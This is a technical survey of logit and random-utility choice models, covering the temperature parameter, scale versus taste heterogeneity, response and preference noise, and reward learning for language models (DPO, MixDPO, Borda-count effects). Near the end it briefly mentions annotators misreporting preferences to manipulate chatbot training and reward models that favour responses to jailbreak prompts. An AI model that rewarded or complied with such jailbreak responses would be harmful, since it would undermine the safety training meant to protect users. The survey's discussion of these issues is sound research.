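These results depend heavily on attributes. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, left them out and tried to recover the distribution of people's rankings from choices on varying lists. They found that the data narrow down the distribution but don't fully determine it. For example, suppose half of one population ranks four patients A-B-C-D and half B-A-D-C, while half of another ranks them A-B-D-C and half B-A-C-D. Both populations give the same shares on every possible list, but people who favour A over B also favour C over D in the first population and D over C in the second. Asking each person to choose both between A and B and between C and D would distinguish the two populations.

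Identification also assumes unlimited data, but real surveys have a few hundred or a few thousand respondents, and some features of the distribution are easier to learn than others. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows how choices can determine the averages and covariances of the weights. These fully describe a normal distribution, but distributions of other shapes can share them. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) proves that if the analyst assumes no particular shape, the quantiles and the share of people whose weight is below a given value are harder to estimate than an ordinary average. Normally, four times as many respondents halve the error, but no method can guarantee that for these quantities. One of them is the share of the public that would count an attribute against a patient instead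 of for one.

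## Mathematical results: the temperature parameter

Repeating a question or adding a third option can settle some of what single answers leave open about the weights $w$, but neither lets us estimate the sensitivity β separately, because logit probabilities depend only on the product $\beta w$. If we multiply β by any positive number and divide every weight by the same number, the probabilities for every possible list of options stay the same, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two versions. For example, a utility gap of 3 at β = 1 and a gap of 1 at β = 3 both give a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%. A respondent who feels strongly and answers with ordinary care can therefore give the same pattern of answers as one who has a mild preference and answers very carefully. Software usually sets β to 1 and reports the product as if it were the weights. Mixed logit has the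 same limitation, since it estimates how the product varies across people.

The ratio of one person's weights does not depend on β, because β cancels. One of the invented respondents in the kidney example gave a dependent 1.9 points and a year of life 0.1, so a dependent counted as much as 19 years. If this person answered with β = 3, the software would report 5.7 and 0.3, and the ratio would still be 19. For the respondent who gave a year of life 0.3 points, a dependent counts as much as about 6 years. An analyst can therefore tell which of the two would give up more years of life for the sake of a dependent. But if the software reports a weight on dependents of 5.7 for one person and 1.9 for another, the analyst cannot conclude that the first cares three times as much. Similarly, if a laboratory survey gives weights twice as large as an online one, the people in the laboratory did not necessarily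 care more, since they may only have had fewer distractions.

### Averaging weights across people

An allocation rule requires one set of weights, most obviously the average of the respondents' estimates. Suppose a careful respondent with β = 3 and a distracted one with β = 1 have opposite priorities.

| | Extra decade of life | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Careful respondent's weights | 1 | 2 |
| Distracted respondent's weights | 2 | 1 |
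| Average weights | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Careful respondent's estimates (β = 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Distracted respondent's estimates (β = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average estimates | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A patient who has a dependent ties with one who would gain an extra decade under the average weights, but leads by 1 under the average estimates. The second result matches the careful respondent's preference, although nobody decided that consistent people should have more say. The weights in an allocation rule can therefore change when the noise in people's answers changes, even if their values stay the same.

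Fitting a single logit model to everyone's answers limits the effect, because no respondent can choose an option more than 100% of the time, but doesn't eliminate it. In this example, the careful respondent would favour the patient with the dependent in 95% of answers and the distracted one would in 27%, or 61% overall.

Another remedy is to rescale each person's estimates so that their absolute values add up to 1 before averaging. This restores the tie but requires the moral assumption that everyone's preferences are equally strong. It also gives people who clicked at random as much influence as anyone else, even though their estimates might be 0.02 and −0.01 purely by chance. Even listing the two respondents' weights as 1 and 2, as the table does, assumes a common unit that can't be inferred from choices.

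### The dispute over scale and taste

Choice modellers call β the scale, and have argued for three decades about whether differences in scale can be separated from differences in weights. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two data sets. If two groups have the same values but different amounts of noise, every weight estimated for one group should be the same multiple of the corresponding weight for the other. Estimates of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.6 in one group and 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3 in the other fit this pattern, and the multiple of 2 is the ratio of the groups' scales. A statistical test can reject the pattern when no single multiple works. When one does, the conclusion that the groups differ only in noise still depends on assuming that they share their values, because a group that cared half as much about every attribute would produce the same estimates.

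Louviere and others later applied the idea to individuals. They argued that much of what mixed logit reports as differences in taste is really a difference in how random people's choices are. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that appeared in print in 2010, built a model with both kinds of variation. In it, person $n$'s weight on attribute $k$ is

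$$\beta_n \bar w_k + \left[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\beta_n\right]\delta_{nk}.$$

Here $\bar w_k$ is the population's average weight, $\delta_{nk}$ is person $n$'s deviation from it, and $\beta_n$ is a positive number that averages 1 across people. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, $\beta_n$ multiplies both the average weight and the deviation, as a sensitivity should, and at γ = 1 it multiplies only the average weight.

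Fiebig and colleagues fitted the model to ten choice experiments, on subjects from medical procedures to pizza delivery. They also fitted ordinary mixed logit with normally distributed weights and a simpler model in which only β varies. On two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying β beat mixed logit in all ten experiments. It better described people who nearly always follow a single attribute and people who seem to choose almost at random. Fiebig and colleagues concede that choices do not identify the size of the noise, so the data cannot distinguish noisier people from people whose weights are all smaller. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, fitted a similar model and interpreted its results as separate measurements of scale and taste.

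Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that the two cannot be separated. They reanalysed a Danish survey in which 2,197 people each chose up to eight times between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They measured fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed answers. When the weights were normal and could be correlated, adding a random β raised the log-likelihood by 307, a very large gain for one extra parameter. But multiplying a normal weight by a lognormal β also makes the distribution skewed, with longer tails, and this change in shape might account for the gain.

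They therefore repeated the analysis with lognormal weights. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a random β no longer changes the shape of the distribution.

| Model with lognormal weights | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Estimated spread of ln β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 4 | −9,462.8 | none assumed |
| Correlated weights | 5 | −9,326.7 | none assumed |
| Independent weights, random β | 5 | −9,326.5 | 1.86 |
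| Correlated weights, random β | 6 | −9,323.9 | 0.12 |

The two five-parameter models fit equally well because they are the same model written in two ways. In one, everybody has the same β, while in the other a person one standard deviation above the middle has a β more than six times the median. If the people who mind delay most also mind cost most, we can describe this as either a correlation between two tastes or a shared multiplier. The six-parameter model has more parameters than the data can determine, and its spread of 0.12 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

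On the survey data, a model that let only β vary, and so attributed all differences between travellers to noise, fitted far better than plain logit. That doesn't show that Danish travellers share one set of values, because models that let the weights vary fitted much better still. The β-only model also cut the estimated value of an hour's travel time from about 38 kroner to 9.

Hess and Train (2017) argue in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that differences in β are only one of many possible sources of correlation, since they make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. In their example, shoppers for efficient appliances may respond to both rebates and cheap loans because they like incentives in general, which raises the correlation between the two weights. Differences in β also raise it, while some shoppers' dislike of borrowing lowers it because they want only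 the rebate. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, no analysis of the choices can divide it among these three causes. A mixed logit model with ten varying weights has 45 correlations, and the usual version of the generalised model replaces them all with one number, which picks up correlation from any source. According to Hess and Train, a researcher can conclude at most that the data do not reject the pattern that differences in β alone would produce.

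The critics are right about the mathematics, and Fiebig and colleagues had already granted the main premise. Fiebig and colleagues' ten experiments still show that independent normal distributions often describe people's weights badly, and that scaling all of a person's weights together describes them better. But concluding that respondents share the same values and differ only in noise requires evidence beyond their choices. Hess and Rose suggest linking β to something researchers measure, such as a characteristic of the respondent or answers to other questions. This works only if what they measure affects the noise but not the values. Tired respondents, for example, may answer more randomly, but they may also start to ignore some attributes.

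### Three justifications of the formula

The meaning of β depends on why the formula holds. If the formula comes from Gumbel noise, the temperature τ is the size of either people's errors in perceiving utilities or the part of their utility that the analyst cannot see.

Without Gumbel noise, Jeon and colleagues derived the formula as the most random behaviour of a chooser whose average utility falls short of the best available by some amount ε. They measured randomness by entropy, $-\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)$, which is higher when the choice probabilities are more spread out. Maximising it with a Lagrange multiplier β on average utility and another, μ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

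$$-\ln P(i) - 1 + \beta u_i - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(i) \propto e^{\beta u_i}.$$

In this derivation β falls as ε rises, so a more tolerant chooser has a lower β. But β also depends on the options, which makes it hard to treat as a personal trait. Suppose a person tolerates an average shortfall of 0.27. If two options differ by 1, the person picks the worse one 27% of the time, and β is 1. If they differ by 3, the person can pick the worse one only 9% of the time, and β is about 0.8. If they differ by 0.3, choosing at random loses only 0.15 on average, so a person who only wants to stay within the tolerance can do that, with β = 0.

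A third justification treats inconsistent choice as a sensible economy of effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) considered a person who doesn't know at the start how good each option is and can find out at a cost of λ per unit of information. They measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty, again using entropy. A person who weighs the value of a better choice against this cost will choose with probabilities

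$$P(i) = \frac{q_i\, e^{u_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{u_j/\lambda}},$$

where $q_i$ is how often the person would pick option $i$ on average, over all the utilities it might turn out to have. If the options look alike at the start, the $q_i$ are equal and the formula is the ordinary logit with β = 1/λ. If they are not, two equally good options need not get equal shares. A respondent who expects the patient on the left to be the better candidate and has $q$ = 0.6 for that side will choose it 60% of the time when the utilities are equal.

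In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) let λ depend on how long a person has to decide. With no time, only the initial bias counts. As the time allowed increases, λ falls toward zero, and in the limit the person always picks the best option. Noise of this kind should shrink when people have more time, whereas noise from unobserved differences between people should not. The model also implies that someone may answer a hypothetical survey with a low β because a better answer isn't worth the effort, but choose much more consistently on a real transplant committee, even though their values are the same.

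### Noise in the answer and noise in the weights

All three justifications treat utility as fixed and place the randomness between that utility and the answer, which psychologists call response noise. A person's weights may also fluctuate from one question to the next, which is called preference noise. Mixed logit can represent preference noise if the model draws new weights for every question instead of once for each person.

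Response noise and preference noise can be almost impossible to tell apart on a difficult pair. Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has waited longer, which is worth 2 points. Under response noise, the respondent always gives a year of life 0.3 points, so A leads by 1 point and the respondent chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1. Under preference noise, the respondent makes no errors, but the weight on a year of life is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The respondent chooses A whenever the weight exceeds 0.2, which happens 75% of the time.

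Suppose the patients are identical except that A would gain one more year. The utility gap is 0.3, so response noise predicts that A will get only 57% of the answers. Preference noise predicts 100%, because an extra year counts in A's favour at every weight between 0.1 and 0.5. People's actual choices fall between these predictions. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) report in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that people in experiments sometimes choose plainly inferior gambles, but much less often than models with only response noise predict. Models with only preference noise predict that they never will. The near-perfect agreement on the uncontroversial kidney pairs from Boerstler and colleagues can't distinguish the two kinds of noise in choices between patients, since both predict it when one patient is far better. A pair in which one patient is only slightly better would be more informative.

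When a person's preferences vary and their choices also contain logit noise, the majority choice can be the opposite of their usual preference. Bhatia and Loomes consider a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The utility of $x$ dollars is $x^\alpha$, so a person with α below 1 is risk-averse and prefers the certain $5. Bhatia and Loomes let one person's α vary uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, with an average of 0.9, and add logit noise with β = 1. With only the variation in α, the person would take the gamble whenever α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time. With only the logit noise and α fixed at 0.9, the person would take it 43% of the time. With both, the person takes it 53% of the time, despite being risk-averse on average and at most moments.

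This happens because utility differences grow quickly with α. At α = 1.4, the gamble's utility is higher by 3, and the person chooses it 95% of the time. At α = 0.4, the certain $5 has the higher utility by only 0.65, so the person still chooses the gamble 34% of the time. The person's answers therefore reflect their bolder moods more reliably than their cautious ones.

Comparisons between people can go wrong for the same reason. In another example from Bhatia and Loomes, a man takes this gamble 53% of the time and a woman 47%, so he seems bolder. If only his preferences fluctuate, his central α is about 0.9 and hers about 0.95, so he is more cautious. Fitting a model that leaves out one kind of noise doesn't help. When Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both kinds and fitted a model with only response noise, the estimates made risk-neutral people and some risk-seeking people look risk-averse.

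### When logit noise hides risk aversion

When utility is a weighted sum, increasing a respondent's weight on years of life always makes logit predict more choices of the patient who would gain more years. Apesteguia and Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that the corresponding property can fail for attitudes to risk. Someone who becomes more risk-averse should take a risky gamble less often, but a standard logit model can predict that they will take it more often.

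For example, suppose a person chooses between $3 for certain and a coin flip that pays $1 or $7. The utility of $x$ dollars is $(1-e^{-\rho x})/\rho$, a common formula in which higher ρ means more risk aversion and ρ = 0 means none. With β = 10, logit gives the following probabilities.

| Risk aversion ρ | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 21% |
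| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 49% |

As ρ rises, the formula flattens the whole utility curve. The certain $3 remains the better option for this person, but its utility advantage shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so the predicted probability of taking the gamble approaches 50%. Someone extremely averse to risk would therefore look like someone who is nearly indifferent. A person who takes the gamble 21% of the time could have a ρ of 0.35 or of 1, and we can't tell which from this question. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that such models may fail to identify risk aversion and may give biased estimates.

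They propose putting the randomness in ρ instead. In the example, the person takes the gamble whenever their ρ at that moment is below about 0.24, so shifting the whole distribution of ρ upwards can only make that rarer. This solves the problem but brings back the implausible prediction that nobody ever picks a plainly inferior option, so a realistic model probably needs some response noise too.

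Risk aversion and β can be hard to separate even when the data identify both in principle. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, give an example with two pairs of gambles from a set that researchers often use. A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and β = 0.0188 would both choose the same gamble in the first pair 74% of the time and the same gamble in the second pair 63% of the time, to the nearest percentage point. No realistic number of choices between these gambles would distinguish the two people.

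The same β can also imply different levels of consistency for different people. Olschewski and colleagues compare a risk-averse and a risk-seeking person, each choosing between a lottery and a sure amount 2 units below what the lottery is worth to them. At β = 1, the risk-averse person picks the lottery 68% of the time and the risk-seeking person 99%, because the risk-seeking person's utility curve is much steeper at these amounts. The risk-seeking person's β would have to fall to 0.15 for the two to be equally consistent. Rescaling utility to a common range reduces this problem and improves estimates of consistency, but it can make estimates of risk preference worse.

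### Estimating noise and utility together

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate the size of the noise together with a person's utility for money. They assume no formula for utility, only that it rises with the amount, that each extra dollar adds no more than the last, and that it never rises too steeply. They also fix utility at 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, which leaves the size of the Gumbel noise as a free parameter. They then look for the utility curve and noise level that make the observed choices most probable.

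Suppose a person's utility is 0 at $0, 0.6 at $50 and 1 at $100, and the temperature is 0.1. The person chooses between $50 for certain, with utility 0.6, and an even chance of $100 or nothing, with expected utility 0.5. The difference of 0.1 divided by the temperature is 1, so the person takes the certain option 73% of the time. Multiplying all the utilities and the temperature by 10 would leave the predictions unchanged, and only the rule that the best outcome has utility 1 excludes this rescaling.

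Chen and Liu prove that for gambles with a finite number of outcomes the search reduces to a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. They also bound the error for a given number of questions and test the method on a simulated investor. But they acknowledge in a footnote that choices don't identify utility and noise separately. The method measures noise as a share of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. This unit is sensible for one person, but comparing two people with it assumes that the distance matters equally to both, though $100 may mean much more to one of them. For kidney allocation, the analogous assumption would be that every respondent sees the same difference in importance between the best and worst candidates.

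Fixing the endpoints also doesn't guarantee that the model avoids the problem with risk aversion. On this scale, an extremely cautious person's utility can be close to 1 for $1, $3 and $7 alike, so logit again predicts that they choose almost at random. The limit on steepness restricts how strong this effect can be.

### What other data can add

Response times contain information that choices lack. Suppose a person's utility for X is 1 higher than for Y 60% of the time and 2 lower the other 40%. The person usually chooses X, but on average values Y more. Logit and probit rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, and choices from a single pair can't test that assumption.

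Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use the well-documented fact that people decide faster when the options are further apart. In this example the choices of Y would be the fast ones, because they come from gaps of 2. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to X, and $F_X(t)$ and $F_Y(t)$ are the shares of X choices and Y choices that take at most time $t$, their condition for concluding that X has the higher utility is

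$$(1-p)\,F_Y(t) \le p\,F_X(t) \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Data pass this test if, at every moment, at least as many trials have ended in X as in Y. The example fails because its early answers are all Y. When data pass, X's utility is at least as high as Y's, whatever the distribution of the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including logit, pass when X is better, so an analyst who trusts logit loses nothing by using the test.

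If the noise is symmetric, response times can also be used to rank options that the person never compared. Suppose someone prefers Z to both X and Y but takes longer to choose Z over X than Z over Y. That suggests that X is closer to Z in value, and hence better than Y. For each pair, the response time to use is a percentile of the response times when the person chose Z, and which percentile depends on how often they chose it. If they chose Z over X 80% of the time, it is the 25th percentile.

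Even so, response times do not reveal β separately from the scale of the utilities. If we double all the utilities and all the noise, and assume that a utility gap of 2 now takes people as long as a gap of 1 did before, nothing observable changes. Comparing β between people would require assuming that equal gaps take everyone equally long, but some people read faster than others.

Researchers can also ask people for probabilities. If a respondent reports a 73% chance of choosing A, the log-odds are about 1, which is β times the utility gap. Learning as much from ordinary choices would take many repetitions of the same question. The economist Charles Manski recommended asking for probabilities because survey descriptions leave things out, and a probability lets people express their uncertainty about what is missing.

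In *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024) randomly assigned respondents in an Australian survey about cars either to choose between two vehicles or to state the probability of choosing each. The two methods gave broadly similar results, but the stated probabilities showed more variation in preferences for vehicle size and fuel. Only the stated probabilities showed a dislike of cars that run on liquid petroleum gas, which matches what buyers did in later years. They also gave more stable mixed logit estimates.

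Stated probabilities still measure only the product of β and the utility gap, so Kettlewell and colleagues have to fix the average scale, as they would with choices. People also round their answers, which enters the model as further error. A respondent who says 50% about two patients might be unsure, consider them equal, or want a lottery.

A calibration task comes closest to measuring β directly, because the experimenter knows the utilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a suitable task, in which people choose between square barcodes and receive a euro for every black cell. If utility is measured in euros and someone picks a code with 248 black cells over one with 238 on 73% of trials, then 10β is about 1, so β is about 0.1 per euro.

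That figure can't be applied directly to the kidney choices, because nobody knows how many euros a point of moral utility is worth. It could still help an analyst compare people. If the careful respondent from the averaging example had three times the distracted one's β when judging barcodes, the analyst might assume the same ratio when they choose between patients and divide the careful respondent's estimates by 3. This would recover the weights of 1 and 2 and restore the tie. The assumption is strong, because a person can judge barcodes quickly and accurately and still be torn between a patient with a dependent and a patient with longer to live.

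## Machine-learning experiments that vary or learn the temperature

Machine learning uses the logit formula in reward learning, where a program infers what people value from their choices and then tries to provide it. The program starts with a set of candidate reward functions. Each gives every outcome a number, much as a set of weights gives every patient a utility. The program uses the logit formula to compute how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate, and it favours the candidates that make them most probable. This requires a value for β, and most programs use one fixed value for everybody, often 1.

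Choices reveal only the product of β and the weights, so a wrong β does no harm if the program can rescale its rewards freely. Often it can't, because its list of candidate rewards is limited or because it combines several kinds of choices with different amounts of noise. The first experiments to measure the harm used small simulated worlds.

### Early experiments on simulated and real choosers

These experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and their methods are now dated, but they show what goes wrong when a program misjudges β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people moving around a grid of coloured squares, where each square's reward depended on its colour. A program had to work out the rewards from a list of 1,000 candidates. It could learn from demonstrations of a good path, comparisons between two paths,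 or the moment at which a person stopped a robot that was following a path.

In a calibration phase, the simulated person pursued four reward functions that the program already knew and gave five responses for each. The program chose the β that made these responses most probable, then used it to learn an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β. Assuming β = 1 did much less harm when they were less noisy than that value implies.

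A short calculation shows why one of the two errors does more harm than the other. Suppose a person values A more than B by 1 and has a β of 1, so that 73 of 100 answers favour A. The program compares the true gap of 1 with a rival candidate under which A and B are equally good, so every answer has a probability of 50%. The table shows the logarithm of the probability of all 100 answers under each candidate.

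| β assumed by the program | True gap | No difference | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −63.0 | −69.3 | True gap |
| 1 | −58.3 | −69.3 | True gap |
| 3 | −85.9 | −69.3 | No difference |

The program still reaches the right conclusion, with less confidence, when the assumed β is three times too low, but rejects it when the assumed β is three times too high. Raising β from 1 to 3 increases the probability of each answer for A from 73% to 95% but cuts that of each answer for B from 27% to 5%. Predicting a choice well can improve the fit only by a limited amount, because no probability can exceed 1, but the penalty for a surprising choice has no limit.

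Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also state that when a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the best-fitting candidates, whatever β the program assumes. This isn't true in general, because a candidate that exaggerates the reward gap between options can fit error-free answers better than the true reward does. Their proof misses this because it leaves out the denominator of the logit formula. Their simulations still support their advice to guess low without a good estimate of β.

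A fitted β also improved learning from simulated people who ignored distant rewards or cared mostly about the most intense moments, but not from those who overestimated or underestimated their luck. In all of these cases, a program given the exact bias often did far better still.

The best kind of question also depends on β. A very consistent person reveals the most about the reward through a demonstration, which is a choice among all possible paths. A noisy person is likely to take a path that reveals little, so a comparison between two well-chosen paths is more informative. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of question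 to ask. Seven people are too few to measure the size of these effects.

### When irrational choices are more informative

A perfectly consistent person always chooses A, whether its advantage is 0.1 or 3. Someone with β = 1 chooses A 52% of the time when the advantage is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so an observer can infer the size of the advantage from how often the person errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some cases an observer can learn everything about the reward from noisy choices but nothing from perfectly rational ones.

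They also simulated people with various biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They told the program which bias each person had. With enough data, the program learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at some setting of every bias except one modelled on loss aversion.

In a driving simulation, the program estimated which of four reward functions a driver had from how the driver merged into traffic. A program that learned nothing would have an average log loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 (lower is better).

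| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The most far-sighted driver merged much the same way under all four rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about the driver's reward. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, which revealed that preference.

But this benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat biased people as if they followed the logit formula with β = 10, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Its estimates were often much better when it modelled the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. The people in these experiments were all simulated, and researchers rarely know which bias a real person has.

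Fitting β also can't capture a habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A program that is given the person's reward and treats each day's deviation as independent noise still predicts route B on the fifth day. The paper instead applies the exponential formula to whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. In this model the person draws one policy and keeps it, so four days on route A are strong evidence that the fifth will be the same. Mixed logit treats repeated survey answers similarly when it draws a person's weights once and uses them for all the answers. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the policy-based method predicted real players far better than the usual formula, and about as well as a program trained on much more human data.

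### Training language models on pairs of answers

Developers now use reward learning mostly to train language models. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

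The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimization (DPO). It defines the reward of a response as the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of this training. Let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is the negative logarithm of the logit probability of the annotator's choice. The developer fixes β, commonly at 0.1.

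*MixDPO* replaces the fixed β with a distribution $p(\beta)$ and minimises

$$-\ln \int_0^\infty \sigma(\beta\Delta)\,p(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

This is mixed logit with a random sensitivity that follows either a lognormal or a gamma distribution. Training adjusts the distribution's parameters along with the language model's. For the lognormal, the software approximates the integral with 16 random draws at each update. For the gamma, the integral exactly equals an infinite series, which the software cuts off after 1,000 terms. Training takes about 2% longer with the lognormal and 10% longer with the gamma.

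The researchers used three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators from several cultures, though only its English part was used. Anthropic HH, which covers helpful and harmless responses, has about 115 annotators. The researchers trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested each on 425 examples per dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo judged a trained model's response better than one from the same model before preference training.

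| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal β | Gamma β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain of 11.2 points is the gamma version's lead over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. On Anthropic HH, the gamma version did worse than DPO by 11 points with one model and 17 with the other. The lognormal version was ahead of DPO in all six comparisons, but mostly by less than 3 points. With 425 examples, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 5 points from chance alone.

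The paper's appendix gives different figures for the same comparison on PRISM with Pythia. DPO scores 58.7% and the gamma version 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. DPO's score differs by more than 7 points between the two sets of results, which is larger than most of the improvements in the table.

*MixDPO* also reports results by subgroup on PRISM, using pairs of responses judged by people rather than by GPT-4-Turbo. For each pair, the researchers measured the margin, on a logarithmic scale, by which the model made the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Under ordinary DPO, small education groups tended to have lower margins than the average, which an average over all comparisons hid. With Pythia, both new versions matched or raised the average margin for every subgroup by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. But an average margin can rise because margins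 grow on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so the increase doesn't show how many more people got the response they preferred.

### Varying β models strength but not direction

If Δ is positive, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is above 50% for every positive β, so its average over any distribution of positive β is too; if Δ is negative, both are below 50%. The distribution of β therefore never changes which response the model predicts people will favour. In the kidney example, the model could describe a population in which everyone favours patient A, some strongly and some barely, but if one person favours A and another favours B, it has to treat one of them as mistaken. *MixDPO* acknowledges this and presents its method as a model of how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

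The method also averages over β separately for each comparison, as if a new person gave every answer. PRISM has many answers from the same annotators, so a model could instead draw one β per person. Unless it does, the spread of β can't be used to tell whether some annotators are consistently more decisive than others. As the researchers expected, the learned spread was smaller on Anthropic HH than on the other two datasets, but the difference could come from the prompts as well as the people.

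Averaging over β may help for a simpler reason. It makes training correct less for answers that contradict what the model has learned from the rest. Suppose the model has learned a reward gap of 5 between two responses, and an annotator chooses the one with the lower reward. With β fixed at 1, this choice has a probability of 0.7%, and training strongly reduces the gap. If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the probability is 13%, and the correction is about a seventh as large. This is useful when such answers are mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of people who really disagree.

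The evidence for this explanation in the appendix is mixed. With a lognormal distribution fixed at its starting values, Pythia won 63.5% of comparisons on PRISM, while the three versions that learned the distribution won between 61% and 65%. But learning helped a lot with the gamma distribution.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Representing people who want different things requires varying the rewards themselves. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when training ignores such differences. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's data, including who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and whether they made a mistake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and prefer responses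 that leave out federal grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, even though the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

A Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

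For example, suppose 60% of people rank three patients A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. If patient C were not in the data, the model would rank A first.

The people who favour A also have a reason to lie, because if they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could manipulate a chatbot's training in this way.

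If everyone prefers one option to another, Borda count also ranks that option higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn from people whose other preferences conflict. In practice, reward models match Borda count only approximately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real data cover few of the possible pairs and that a reward model has to generalise from them to new prompts and responses.

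Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators looked for helpful responses and others looked for harmless ones. A response that explains how to do something dangerous may please one group and alarm the other, so its distribution is wide. Penalising wide distributions when ranking responses made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

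The wide distribution shows that something is missing from the data, but not whose preferences differ or how. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that the method was mainly meant to detect hidden context, not to serve individual users. The newer work is designed to learn from a mixed crowd and still adapt to each person.

### Models with several sets of values

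Low-rank reward modelling, a 2025 successor by Bose and colleagues, is close to mixed logit with varying weights. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it, the method learns a small number of basic reward functions from the whole population, then gives each annotator a weight on each function. These functions play the same role as attributes such as waiting time, except that the program learns them. With four basic functions, a new person's preferences are described by four weights, which the program can estimate from a few comparisons. Since the weights can differ from person to person, two people can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

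*AllotNet* (2026) uses a similar idea for decisions about who should receive humanitarian aid. It has several sets of weights, called experts, and recorded facts about the context determine how much each set counts. This resembles a latent class model in which the size of each group depends on the situation. The researchers tested the method on an artificial population whose preferences they had chosen, so the test shows whether it can recover known differences but not whether real people divide into such groups.

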